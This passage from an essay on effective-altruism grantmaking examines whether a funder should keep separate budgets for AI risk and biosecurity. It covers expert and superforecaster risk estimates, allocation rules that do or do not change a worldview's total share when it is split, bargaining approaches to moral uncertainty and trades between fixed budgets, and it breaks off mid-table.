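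This doesn't prove that the experts were right about extinction, because the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. But the timing of advanced AI was one of the main disagreements. When the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

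The Forecasting Research Institute put the question to a newer panel in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity. In the rapid case, the same experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

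The institute published no separate biological figure from that survey, and its recent work on biology concerns much smaller events. For its 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if the language models behind chatbots acquired certain biological skills.

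That 0.3% isn't directly comparable with the 10% for AI. The 0.3% is the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, while the 10% is the risk, over the rest of the century, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 8,000 times as many. The 2022 tournament therefore remains the best direct comparison, although its AI forecasts are out of date.

A split is also harder to make when AI risk overlaps with other risks, because two separate teams would have to share more projects. The median expert on the 2026 panel attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow case and 67% in the rapid one. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.

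### Whether probabilities can settle the dispute

People who favour a single budget can point out that all the tournament's participants, including the sceptics, gave probabilities. Asked how to divide a hypothetical extra $10,000 between the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. AI came second, behind nuclear war, only when superforecasters divided $50 billion from scratch in the final survey. A funder could treat these answers as ordinary estimates and combine them.

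A sceptic might reply that people who are required to give a number will give one even if they have no considered estimate. In a related survey of the public, participants' estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed by the format, but nobody had tested this.

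Argument didn't bring the two sides together either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor generalists materially changed the other side's views after four months of discussion, even with rewards for persuasion. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought AI sceptics and worriers together in a smaller project, and expected to close only about one percentage point of their roughly 20-point gap. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts often doubt research on catastrophic AI risk. The sceptics in the tournament easily pass Karnofsky's informal test, since they are reasonable people who know the arguments and still reject them.

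So there does seem to be a dispute about method here, and a calculation can't resolve it fairly. But it does far less damage than the dispute over the far future did. There, the calculation favoured the far future overwhelmingly even for a donor who was 99% convinced by the sceptics, so doubt made no practical difference. Between AI and biosecurity, doubt makes a large difference. Take the experts' figures of 3% for extinction from AI and 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens. A donor who gives only a 10% chance that the reasoning about AI is any good, and treats the risk as negligible otherwise, can lower the first figure to

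3% × 0.1 = 0.3%,

and biosecurity now looks more than three times as important. Sceptics need a protected bucket when a calculation would overrule them however much they doubt it. Here an ordinary discount is enough, provided that they don't have to apply it to engineered pathogens too.

They still have to persuade their colleagues to use the discount. An outvoted sceptic may get nothing from a single budget, while a separate biosecurity budget would guarantee a share. That is an advantage, but anyone who loses an ordinary factual argument could ask for the same protection.

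### Incidents and experiments

The sceptic's complaint was also stronger when AI had done little harm. In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, Founders Pledge calls the risks "no longer hypothetical" and points to Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that can break into computer networks on its own. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group in 2022, gave 70%.

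Researchers have also begun to measure some of the dangers directly. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use mid-2025 language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forecasters had expected 27% with the models and 12% without.

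After seeing the trial's results, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together. The trial may not fully explain these changes, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. Biosecurity estimates were far from settled in the first survey, where the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

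The models in that trial are now old. The forecasters said that if a repeat found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. People normally handle a factual dispute by revising their estimates in response to evidence, so this counts against a separate worldview for at least this part of AI risk.

A break-in at a computer network or a failed attempt to clone DNA is little evidence about whether a future AI would try to seize control from humanity. A cautious donor in 2026 could reasonably fund work against the misuse of AI and still refuse to fund work on preventing an AI takeover. That would again divide AI risk itself rather than separate it from other causes.

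### Where the splitting would stop

The case for a separate budget is at least as strong for nuclear war as for biosecurity. Countries have built thousands of nuclear warheads, and one country has used nuclear weapons in war. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. Both arguments for separating biosecurity from AI therefore apply to nuclear war, because it has a historical record and its worst case is less likely than AI's to be irreversible. Climate change, which scientists have measured for decades, would be the next to get its own budget. Funders would then have to split the AI budget into cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of control, since the evidence for each is different.

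Chappell's distinction between moderate and extreme speculation would avoid this, because it needs only two buckets however many threats there are. But it would group AI-assisted hacking with influenza, and mirror bacteria with AI takeover. That would be awkward for specialist staff and for donors who think of themselves as supporting a cause.

More budgets also make it harder to respond to new information. If AI's share of catastrophic risk could be either 30% or 67%, depending on how fast the technology advances before 2030, a funder will want to move money as it learns which is right. A team with one budget can do this by comparing grants, but with two budgets somebody has to reopen the division between them, and the team that would lose money will know the most about its own area.

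Separate budgets could still make sense for practical reasons. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan already allowed for a "cluster" of long-termist buckets. The funder could set money aside for biosecurity within one worldview, to keep experts on staff or to build a record it can check, without claiming that biosecurity reflects a different view of what matters.

### How other funders draw the line

Other funders group these risks in several ways, and where they give reasons, the reasons are mostly practical.

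Founders Pledge funds AI safety and biosecurity together through its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. It designed the fund for long-termists and for other donors who care about catastrophes, so donors don't have to agree about the far future. At its launch, the fund especially emphasized relations between the great powers, which affect several threats at once. Its current portfolio also covers nuclear risk and great-power coordination. A donor who distrusts arguments about AI can't give to this fund without also paying for AI work, which received over $1 million from it in the first half of 2026.

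Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, groups risks by their source. It describes its Emerging Challenges Fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, as focused on catastrophic risks from emerging technology, such as AI. That description suits engineered pathogens as well as AI but fits natural pandemics poorly. It is therefore close to the boundary a strict sceptic would draw, which separates the two speculative dangers, AI and engineered pathogens, from natural pandemics.

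The clearest recent separation of AI and biosecurity funding came in 2026, when EA Funds replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The new one will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI. EA Funds said it saw fewer opportunities in those areas and had little expertise in them, but didn't claim that they belonged to another worldview. The restriction applies only "for now", which suggests that hiring a biosecurity specialist might be enough to change it.

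The new fund is also broader than a catastrophic-risk fund in that it will consider grants on digital sentience and on making a good future better, though it expects these to be a small minority. It is defined by a technology, AI, whereas Coefficient Giving's portfolio is named for a kind of harm. A donor who wants to prevent extinction from any source now has to look elsewhere to fund work on the other risks that the old fund's name covered.

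Nuclear risk has its own pool of money too. Founders Pledge set up a consortium with Longview, PAX sapiens and Carnegie in 2025 because promising nuclear projects often needed more than any one funder could give, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*. The consortium chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and gave them $5.44 million. Founders Pledge still includes nuclear risk in its general fund, so its donors can support this work without choosing a nuclear-only budget.

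## Whether dividing a worldview in two changes what it receives

Dividing a worldview in two can change how much money it receives. Suppose a foundation splits its catastrophic-risk worldview into AI risk and biosecurity, while its staff's beliefs and the available grants stay the same. Some ways of allocating the money would give the two worldviews more in total than the single one received, while others would give them the same amount.

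An allocation rule is invariant under splitting if dividing one worldview into two doesn't change the total money allocated to them. The simplest test divides a worldview into two exact copies, which have the same values and favourite grants and share the original's credence between them. Making copies gives the funder no new information or opportunities, so a rule that gives the copies more money than the original does so only because of how the worldviews are labelled. Such a rule also gives anyone who wants more money for a cause a reason to argue that the cause is really two worldviews.

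### Equal shares

Equal division fails the test. With *n* buckets, each gets 1/*n* of the money. Dividing one of them makes *n* + 1 buckets, and its two halves together get 2/(*n* + 1). With three buckets, the divided view goes from a third of the money to a half. With ten, it goes from 10% to about 18%. The gain is

2/(*n* + 1) − 1/*n* = (*n* − 1)/(*n*(*n* + 1)),

which is positive whenever there is more than one bucket. The other views pay for it, as each drops from 1/*n* to 1/(*n* + 1).

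Merging two views has the opposite effect. The table shows how Open Philanthropy's merger of the two long-termist views would have affected the allocation under equal division and under a scheme that divides the money in stages.

| Scheme | Long-termist | Near-termist, human-centric | Near-termist, animal-inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal buckets | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Three equal buckets, after the merger | 33% | 33% | 33% |
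| Half for each time horizon, then the near-termist half divided | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The two views were merged because they favoured similar grants, which doesn't affect how plausible long-termism is. Equal division would still have cut the long-termists' share by a third.

When a funder divides its money in stages, splitting one bucket doesn't take money from the others. If the funder later divided the long-termist half between AI and biosecurity, neither near-termist bucket would lose anything. But somebody has to choose which question comes first, and that choice affects how much each worldview gets. A funder that first divided its money between people and animals, and then divided the people's half between the present and the future, would give long-termists only a quarter rather than half.

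### Shares by credence

Under division by credence, splitting a worldview in two doesn't change the total it receives. A view with a credence of 40% gets 40% of the money, and if it becomes two views with credences of 25% and 15%, they still get 40% between them. The rule also handles additions sensibly, because it takes money only from the views whose credence fell to make room for the new one. Equal division would have taken money from every other worldview when the funder added scientific and technological progress to its list.

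Dividing a worldview in two leaves its total share unchanged only if the funder also divides its credence between the parts. Probabilities of rival views have to add up to 100%, but other ratings of plausibility don't. Coefficient Giving allocates money according to how "credible or well-supported" it finds each worldview, which could easily mean a rating. Suppose a funder rates catastrophic risk 8 out of 10, and global health and animal welfare 6 each, then divides the money in proportion. Catastrophic risk gets 8/20, or 40%. If the funder instead rates AI risk and biosecurity separately and gives each an 8, together they get 16/28, or 57%. Both ratings may be reasonable, since finding AI risk credible is no reason to find biosecurity less credible.

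AI risk and biosecurity fit badly into a scheme that assigns probabilities to worldviews, because AI and pathogens can both be serious threats, whereas long-termism and near-termism are at least roughly incompatible. Staff could instead estimate how likely each cause is to be the more important one, and divide the long-termist credence accordingly. The total would stay the same, but the split might be a bad one. Someone who is 99% sure that AI is more important may still want to spend a quarter of the money on biosecurity, because the best AI grants run out.

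### Minimums and cut-offs

Dividing a worldview in two can increase what it receives if every bucket is guaranteed a minimum share. Suppose each bucket gets at least 10% of the money, and a worldview with 12% credence gets 12%. If that worldview is divided into two copies with 6% credence each, the guarantee raises each copy's share to 10%, for a total of 20%.

The extra money from dividing a worldview sometimes serves a purpose. In 2018 Open Philanthropy thought that in some causes a funder might have to spend about $20 million a year to attract the best staff and grantees. Two causes that need different specialists cost twice as much to enter as one. Two copies of the same cause could share a team, so a second $20 million would buy nothing new.

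Dividing a bucket adds another minimum if each bucket is promised its own. The funder's 10% floor for straightforward charity instead applied to its total giving, so dividing the other buckets would not have changed it.

Dividing a worldview can also reduce what it receives if there is a cut-off. Worldview diversification covers only worldviews that the funder finds "highly plausible". If that means a credence of at least 10%, a worldview with 12% qualifies, but two versions of it with 6% each get nothing. People who hold a minority view therefore have a reason to present it as one worldview until it passes the cut-off and then divide it into several.

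### Why proportional division is special

Economists have studied the same problem in bankruptcies, where creditors claim more than the firm has left. A creditor might try to get more by dividing a claim among several relatives, or by pooling it with other people's. Barry O'Neill showed in 1982 that, under certain conditions, proportional division is the only rule under which neither tactic works, and later economists proved the same result under weaker conditions.

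Suppose a funder spends its whole budget, looks only at credences, treats views with equal credence equally, and uses a rule under which splitting or merging views doesn't change their combined money. Merging all of one view's rivals into a single view then leaves the rivals' total unchanged, so it doesn't change what is left for the first view. That view's share therefore depends only on its own credence, not on how many rivals it has.

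If ten views each have 10% credence, each gets a tenth of the money, because the rule treats them equally. Merging three of them gives a view with 30% credence, which must get their combined three tenths. Starting with a hundred or a thousand equal views extends the result to finer fractions, so every view must get a share equal to its credence.

A funder can avoid this conclusion by considering something besides credence, such as how much is at stake under each worldview. The default approach does this. It also passes the test, because two copies of a worldview, each with half the original's credence, together add as much to a grant's expected value as the original did. Averaging the default approach with division by credence, one form of the compromise that Open Philanthropy expected, would also pass, but a compromise that included some equal division would fail.

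### How philosophers count moral theories

Philosophers met this problem when they asked how a person should act while unsure which moral theory is true. The simplest answer, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory you find most credible. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism but divides that credence equally between ten versions of it. The other 10% goes to egoism, the view that people should serve their own interests. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so this person must follow egoism, which may require doing something they are 90% sure is wrong.

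Defenders of My Favourite Theory need a rule for counting theories. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, restates one that he and Torpman proposed in 2014. Under this rule, two theories are versions of the same theory only if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This is much stricter than Open Philanthropy's test. A single foreseeable disagreement between the two long-termist views, perhaps about digital minds, would make them separate theories.

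MacAskill objected by describing someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. This person doesn't know how much more, so their credence is split among many versions of the view. Utilitarianism can then win with a small credence that is still larger than that of any single version, even when its recommendation is wrong according to all of them.

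Gustafsson replies that the objection may rest on a feeling that the versions belong together. If they do, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. If they don't, the bias against a theory that contains an arbitrary number might be justified by that arbitrariness. He still rejects My Favourite Theory, because it can lead to a self-defeating series of choices.

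His reply is less useful to a funder than to a philosopher. My Favourite Theory requires only that there be a correct way of counting, but a funder's staff have to agree on what it is, and each of them knows which causes would gain from a given choice.

Newberry and Ord prefer an imaginary parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Dividing a theory's delegates into two groups doesn't change their total number, but it can change the result under some voting rules. Suppose 60 delegates want to spend a budget on catastrophic risks and 40 want to spend it on health. If the option with the most votes wins, catastrophic risks get the whole budget. If the 60 then divide evenly between AI and biosecurity, health wins with 40 votes, against 30 each for AI and biosecurity.

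Newberry and Ord suggest a different rule, under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The money then has a 60% chance of going to AI risk or biosecurity, whether or not the worldview is divided. The delegates in their proposal can also negotiate before voting, so under either rule the AI and biosecurity groups could agree to back a joint budget.

### Bargaining between views

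Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and let the theories bargain. They begin with a fallback, which is what each theory gets if the bargaining fails. For every option, they take each theory's gain over the fallback, raise it to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiply the results:

(gain of view 1)^*p*₁ × (gain of view 2)^*p*₂ × …

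The option with the largest product wins. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 1,000 multiplies every product by the same number and doesn't change which option wins, so the method needs no exchange rate between theories.

It also passes the test for exact copies. Two copies of a view always gain the same amount, *x*, and

*x*^*p*₁ × *x*^*p*₂ = *x*^(*p*₁ + *p*₂).

The copies therefore have exactly the influence of the original.

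In simple cases, the bargaining method divides money in proportion to credence. Suppose one view values only health, the other values only animal welfare, and twice the money always does twice the good. If the fallback is the worst available outcome for each view, a 60% credence in the health view gives health 60% of the budget. But the method rates a lottery with a 60% chance of giving health the whole budget as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their giving would be equally happy to toss a weighted coin. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value.

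*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends dividing donations by credence, and mentions the funder's donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, who appear to do this. It describes a market in which each theory owns a share of the money equal to its credence. Each share goes to whatever its theory ranks highest, unless a trade would benefit both sides. If no such trade exists, the result is division by credence, and splitting a worldview in two doesn't change the total it receives.

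Where a trade is possible, they share out the gains with a version of the bargaining formula that leaves out the credences. They call this difference unimportant for their purposes, but it matters for splitting. Suppose two views can share 12 units of gain. The product *x* × (12 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 6, so each gets half. Now divide one view into two copies. They want the same things, so whenever one gains *x*, the other does too, and the product becomes

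*x* × *x* × (12 − *x*),

which is largest when *x* is 8. The divided view's share of the gains has risen from a half to two thirds, just as it would under equal division. Putting the credences back as powers would return it to 6.

### Why AI and biosecurity are not copies

The proof for exact copies doesn't cover an AI view and a biosecurity view, because the two support different grants. A funder that divided a catastrophic-risk view between them would also have to decide how much value to assign to all other grants under each view, and those decisions can change the total the two views receive.

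Suppose a funder gives 50% credence to a view that values only catastrophic-risk work and 50% to a view that values only health. Bargaining gives each half the money. The funder then divides the catastrophic-risk view into two views with 25% each. The AI view cares only about AI work. The biosecurity view also sees some good in health programmes, because better clinics catch outbreaks sooner, and it values a dollar of health spending at a fifth of a dollar spent on biosecurity. If AI gets *a*, biosecurity *b* and health *h*, the formula looks for the largest value of

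*a*^¼ × (*b* + 0.2*h*)^¼ × *h*^½.

The formula allocates 25% to AI, 12.5% to biosecurity and 62.5% to health. The combined share for the two catastrophic risks falls from 50% to 37.5%. Because health spending also serves some of the biosecurity view's goals, the formula allocates less to biosecurity itself.

The result also depends on the fallback. Kaczmarek and colleagues would start from 25% for AI, 25% for biosecurity and 50% for health, and would allow only changes that leave no view worse off. Moving money from biosecurity to health would leave the biosecurity view worse off, so the total for catastrophic risks would stay at 50%.

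Dividing the budget by credence seems safer than bargaining here, because the split doesn't depend on how valuable each cause is under the other worldviews. But it also leaves out useful information. If health grants reduce biological risk, a funder has some reason to consider that when setting the biosecurity budget.

### Dividing the options, or the decisions

Dividing a cause can change a rule's result even when dividing a worldview does not. MacAskill has proposed using the Borda count, a voting method, for moral theories that rank options but provide no measure of how much better one is than another. An option gets one point from a theory for every option the theory ranks below it, and these points are weighted by the credence in that theory. Splitting a theory into two identical copies, each with half the credence, leaves every option's total unchanged, so dividing a worldview doesn't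 affect the result.

Dividing an option, rather than a worldview, can change which option wins. Suppose a funder has 60% credence in a view that prefers bed nets and 40% in a view that prefers hen campaigns. Under each view, an option earns one point for every option it beats, weighted by the funder's credence in that view. With one hen campaign on the list, nets win by 0.6 points to 0.4. If the list instead has two similar hen campaigns, and both views rank the same one slightly higher, nets beat two options on the first view and score 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The better campaign beats one option on the first view and two on the second, and scores 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4. It now wins, although the funder's credences and each view's preference between hens and nets are unchanged. MacAskill proposes measuring the size of each option, so that half an option counts as half, but critics doubt that there is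 a natural way to do this.

Rescaling moral theories so that their scores are equally spread out has a similar weakness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grantmaker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The worst of his four applications proposes to look for a migraine treatment by injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals. The table shows the totals of their scores, with a credence of 50% in each theory, after the all-species theory is stretched or shrunk to have the same range as the humans-only one.

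| Proposal | All-species score | Humans-only score | Total without the rat proposal | Total with the rat proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 20 | 11.4 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2.9 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | 24 | 11.1 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 | – | −7.1 |

Without the rat proposal, Abdullah should fund the work against the disease. With it, he should fund cash transfers instead, even though he would never accept the rat proposal itself. This happens because the rat proposal is so bad for animals that it increases the range of the all-species scores from 10 to 70, which makes the differences between the other three proposals small by comparison. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that he can avoid this by leaving out any option that is worse than some alternative on every view when he measures the spread.

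Bargaining has a similar problem with how many decisions a person makes at once. In another example, Jenny gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce extinction risk or to help local homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one and strongly favors reducing extinction risk, while common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favors helping the homeless.

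If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. This scores an average of 0 under both theories, on scales that run from −10 to 10. If she bargains over both choices together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. She lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, a combination that scores 9 on both scales.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that people should treat everything they can decide at once as a single decision. For a foundation, this favours setting the budgets for AI, biosecurity, health and animals together. A funder that sets them one at a time may miss a compromise that is better according to every worldview.

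### Ten worldviews and the same money

Karnofsky's 2016 argument from diminishing returns seems to imply that having many worldviews is valuable in itself. In his example, one worldview is five times as good as each of the other nine, and spreading ten budgets evenly does 14 units of good, while concentrating them does 10.

But suppose somebody relabels the best worldview as ten worldviews and gives each of them one budget. The formula for spreading now appears to give 10 × 5 = 50 units of good. The grants are the same as before, though, and money still goes to the weaker ones once the best are funded, so the ten budgets do 10 units of good.

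If the ten labels stood for ten separate lists of equally good grants, the 50 units would be real, but a single bucket could also get them by funding the best grants on each list. The gain comes from having different things to fund, so a separate budget line adds to it only if staff would otherwise have overlooked some of them. AI risk and biosecurity have different grants to fund, which is a reason to support both, and a joint budget can do so.

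The example doesn't support equal budgets either. If ten times the money does twice the good at every scale, the value of the next dollar falls to a fifth whenever spending rises tenfold. A worldview that is five times as good should therefore get ten times as much money as each of the others, or about 53% of the total, with about 5% for each of the other nine. This split does 15.7 units of good, compared with 14 for an even spread. The calculation treats all ten worldviews as comparable on one scale, so it is the default approach with diminishing returns added.

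Karnofsky also considered mistakes. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, and nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units per budget, while another is worth nothing. Spreading the money does at least 1,008 units of good, and betting everything on the apparent best does about 208 on average. This too depends on diminishing returns. If ten budgets did ten times as much good as one, the bet would average

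10 × (10% × 1,000 + 10% × 0 + 80% × 5) = 1,040,

which is slightly more than spreading would achieve. Relabelling doesn't help here either, because a funder can't discover an unexpectedly good cause by giving a second name to one it already supports.

### How people divide money between categories

The rules so far follow formulas, but in practice people choose the numbers, and the categories they are shown can affect their choices. In 2005, Fox, Ratner and Lieb reported experiments in which people allocated money or chose between things to consume. Participants leaned towards spreading their choices evenly over the groups they were shown, so regrouping the same options changed what each option received. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

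In 2011, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo found a similar tendency in companies. Firms' investment leaned towards an even split between their business units, as did experienced managers' decisions in experiments.

Even a moderate tendency of this kind would matter to a large funder. Suppose a staff member would, on reflection, give catastrophic risks 50% of the money, but when she fills in a form, her answer falls halfway between 50% and the share an even split across the rows would give them. If the form has three rows, for health, animals and catastrophic risks, the even split gives catastrophic risks 33%, so she answers about 42%. If AI and biosecurity have separate rows, the even split gives them 50% together, so she answers 50%. On a budget of $1 billion, the extra row would shift about $83 million to catastrophic risks.

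Company budgets are the closer comparison, since they involve large sums and people who allocate money every year. But a funder dividing money between hen welfare and pandemic preparedness has no measure like profit to check its decisions against, so the categories probably have more room to influence them. An even split between business units can also have causes that a foundation may not share, such as managers who fight for their own divisions.

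Other features of a foundation work against the bias. Its staff have often thought about these causes for years, and people with firm opinions should be less influenced by the layout of a form. Open Philanthropy warned in 2018 that an equal split was probably "intuitively appealing for misleading reasons". Its larger allocations have been far from even, with most near-termist money going to people rather than animals. Some smaller ones do look like even splits, such as the equal minimums for science and policy, and the division of its money for straightforward charity into two halves of 5%. There may have been good reasons for these figures, and the one for science came partly from talks with advisers.

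The funder could easily test whether splitting the category changes its total when it asks staff for their preferred allocations, as it planned to do in 2018. Half the staff could receive a form with one row for catastrophic risks, and the other half a form with separate rows for AI and biosecurity. If the two groups' totals for catastrophic risks differed by much, the difference would be an estimate of how much the extra row changes the allocation.

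## Trades and exceptions between budgets

Fixed budgets can lead a funder to pay very different prices for the same kind of good from one year to the next. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) argues that when that happens, moving money between the budgets could do more good for every cause.

### Two causes over two years

Suppose a funder gives one fixed sum to health and another to hen welfare every year. The table shows what the last $1 million in each budget buys, and the next $1 million would buy about as much.

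| Year | Last $1 million for people | Last $1 million for hens | Hen-years that cost as much as one human year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 years of healthy life | 1 million years of hen life | 50 |
| Second | 10,000 years of healthy life | 2 million years of hen life | 200 |

In the first year, the funder buys 1 million hen-years with money that could have bought 20,000 human years, so it acts as if a human year is worth at most 50 hen-years. In the second, it buys 10,000 human years instead of 2 million hen-years, which contradicts the first choice because it treats a human year as worth at least 200 hen-years.

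Now move $1 million from hens to people in the first year, and $1 million back in the second:

- People gain 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000 years of healthy life.
- Hens gain 2 million − 1 million = 1 million years of hen life.

Each cause has received the same amount over the two years, and both have gained. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. The funder can make it without deciding how to weigh the welfare of hens against that of people.

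The loss arises because the exchange rate changes. If it had stayed at 50, moving money would have helped one cause only by hurting the other, even if 50 was a bad rate. Rates probably change in practice. The health figures in the table work out to $50 and $100 per healthy year, the funder's own bars before and after July 2026.

Every extra budget adds pairs of budgets between which this can happen. Three budgets form three pairs, and splitting one of them makes four budgets and six pairs. The 10 or 20 buckets that Cotra described in 2021 would form 45 or 190 pairs.

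Separating the AI and biosecurity budgets would do more harm than most such divisions, if the two causes can be compared. Suppose the last $10 million spent on AI lowers the chance of extinction by 0.002 percentage points, and the last $10 million spent on biosecurity lowers it by 0.001. Moving $10 million from biosecurity to AI would then lower the risk by a further 0.001 points in the same year. Because the two causes share a goal, any difference in what the last dollar achieves is a loss. Nobody agrees on how to weigh hens against people, so a difference there is a clear loss only when it changes from one year to the next. Someone who denies that AI and biosecurity share a measure can reject this argument, but would still face the two-year version.

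### Borrowing from later years

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that the problem has little to do with worldviews, because a single cause with a fixed yearly budget has it too. In the example, the health budget could borrow $1 million from its second year, and the hen budget could save $1 million for its second year. This would produce the same gains as before without moving money between causes.

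Sempere accepted the point, though he noted that borrowing can't reproduce some useful trades, such as a bet in which one side stakes its whole budget. The 2018 plan already let each bucket save money when its current grants were too weak. So the two-year example is a stronger argument against fixed yearly sums than against separate worldviews.

Fixed sums also have a purpose. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, pointed out that if animal funding went from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million, few organisations would survive long enough to use the $300 million. Open Philanthropy also wanted stable budgets because the person who understands a grant rarely understands the alternatives in other causes, so comparing every grant across causes would require people to constantly pool what they know. Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years, or putting a price on the difference between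 committed and uncommitted money.

### Trades or one exchange rate

Causes can also trade with each other. Suppose each budget has a manager who cares only about that cause, and the hen manager lends the health manager $1 million in the first year. Any repayment between $500,000 and $2 million in the second year leaves both causes better off, but the gains vary a great deal:

| Repayment | Gain for people | Gain for hens |
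|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 14,000 years | 200,000 years |
| $1 million | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
| $1.9 million | 1,000 years | 2.8 million years |

Sempere objected that trading between budgets produces "dangling" exchange rates, which depend on accidents such as who bargains better or is more stubborn. He thought a funder would probably do better to set one rate, based on how much it values each cause's results, and apply it to every budget. Since the money came from essentially one donor, he argued, it would be surprising if that donor wanted to forgo gains for every cause.

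Ngo answered that one person can hold several worldviews, and that combining the preferences of several agents need not look like maximising a single value. He added that groups that disagree often vote because there is no natural exchange rate between different agents' preferences. His earlier post, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022), had recommended following each worldview's advice on what to do rather than adopting its probabilities. Michael St. Jules added that Sempere had assumed away most of the difficulty, which is how to choose among several defensible exchange rates.

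The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If the managers made every trade that helped both causes, they would keep moving money until diminishing returns made the two years' exchange rates converge. The funder would then behave as if it had one rate. The two sides still disagree about whether that rate should come from a bargain or from the donor's own reflection, and Sempere's two-year example can't settle this.

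Sempere judged that estimates were fairly advanced in global health, new in animal welfare and very rudimentary in speculative long-termist work. He conceded that research to improve them could in theory cost more than it gained, but thought it would cost less than $10 million, which is under 0.1% of a $10 billion fortune. But spending the money doesn't guarantee an estimate that people on both sides would trust.

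### Lending to a worldview that might be wrong

Ngo favoured some trade but saw a danger in it. People worried about AI might become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the farm animal budget, promising to repay when they feel calmer. That budget is kept separate partly to protect farm animals in case the worry about AI is badly mistaken. Repayment would depend on the judgment of the same worried people, who may never calm down if they are mistaken.

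One remedy is for the borrowers to state in advance what evidence would make them more or less alarmed. Ngo thought this could work but would take a lot of new intellectual work. Sempere still disliked the alternative, in which the funder gives up more and more reduction in AI risk, by the AI side's estimates, for each extra year of animal welfare. Ngo answered that every scheme has some unappealing results, and that they get worse the closer a funder comes to pure maximisation.

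Sempere also imagined a world with only one animal left, a koala. A funder with a fixed animal budget would spend all of it on the koala. St. Jules replied that this happens only if the funder defines budgets by cause. Under the animal-inclusive worldview, people matter as well as animals, so its money would go to people once animals became very expensive to help.

The reply works for the funder's three worldviews of 2018, but not for a budget reserved for AI risk. If the good AI grants ran out, the funder would spend a long-termist budget on biosecurity instead, but it would have to save an AI budget or spend it on weak AI grants. Sempere's objection therefore applies more strongly to budgets defined by a cause than to budgets defined by a set of values.

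### Deals made before the facts are known

Borrowing only moves money between years, but Open Philanthropy proposed deals in which each side's share would depend on how the world turned out. Long-termists might receive more than their original share if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse within 100 years appeared to be above some level, and near-termists might receive more if it appeared to be below some other level.

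To see why both would agree, suppose each side has $100 million and that high and low risk are equally likely. A million dollars of long-termist grants does 10 units of good if the risk is high and 1 unit if it is low. A million dollars of near-termist grants saves 200 lives in either case. The two sides agree to divide the money like this:

| | Long-termists | Near-termists |
|---|---|---|
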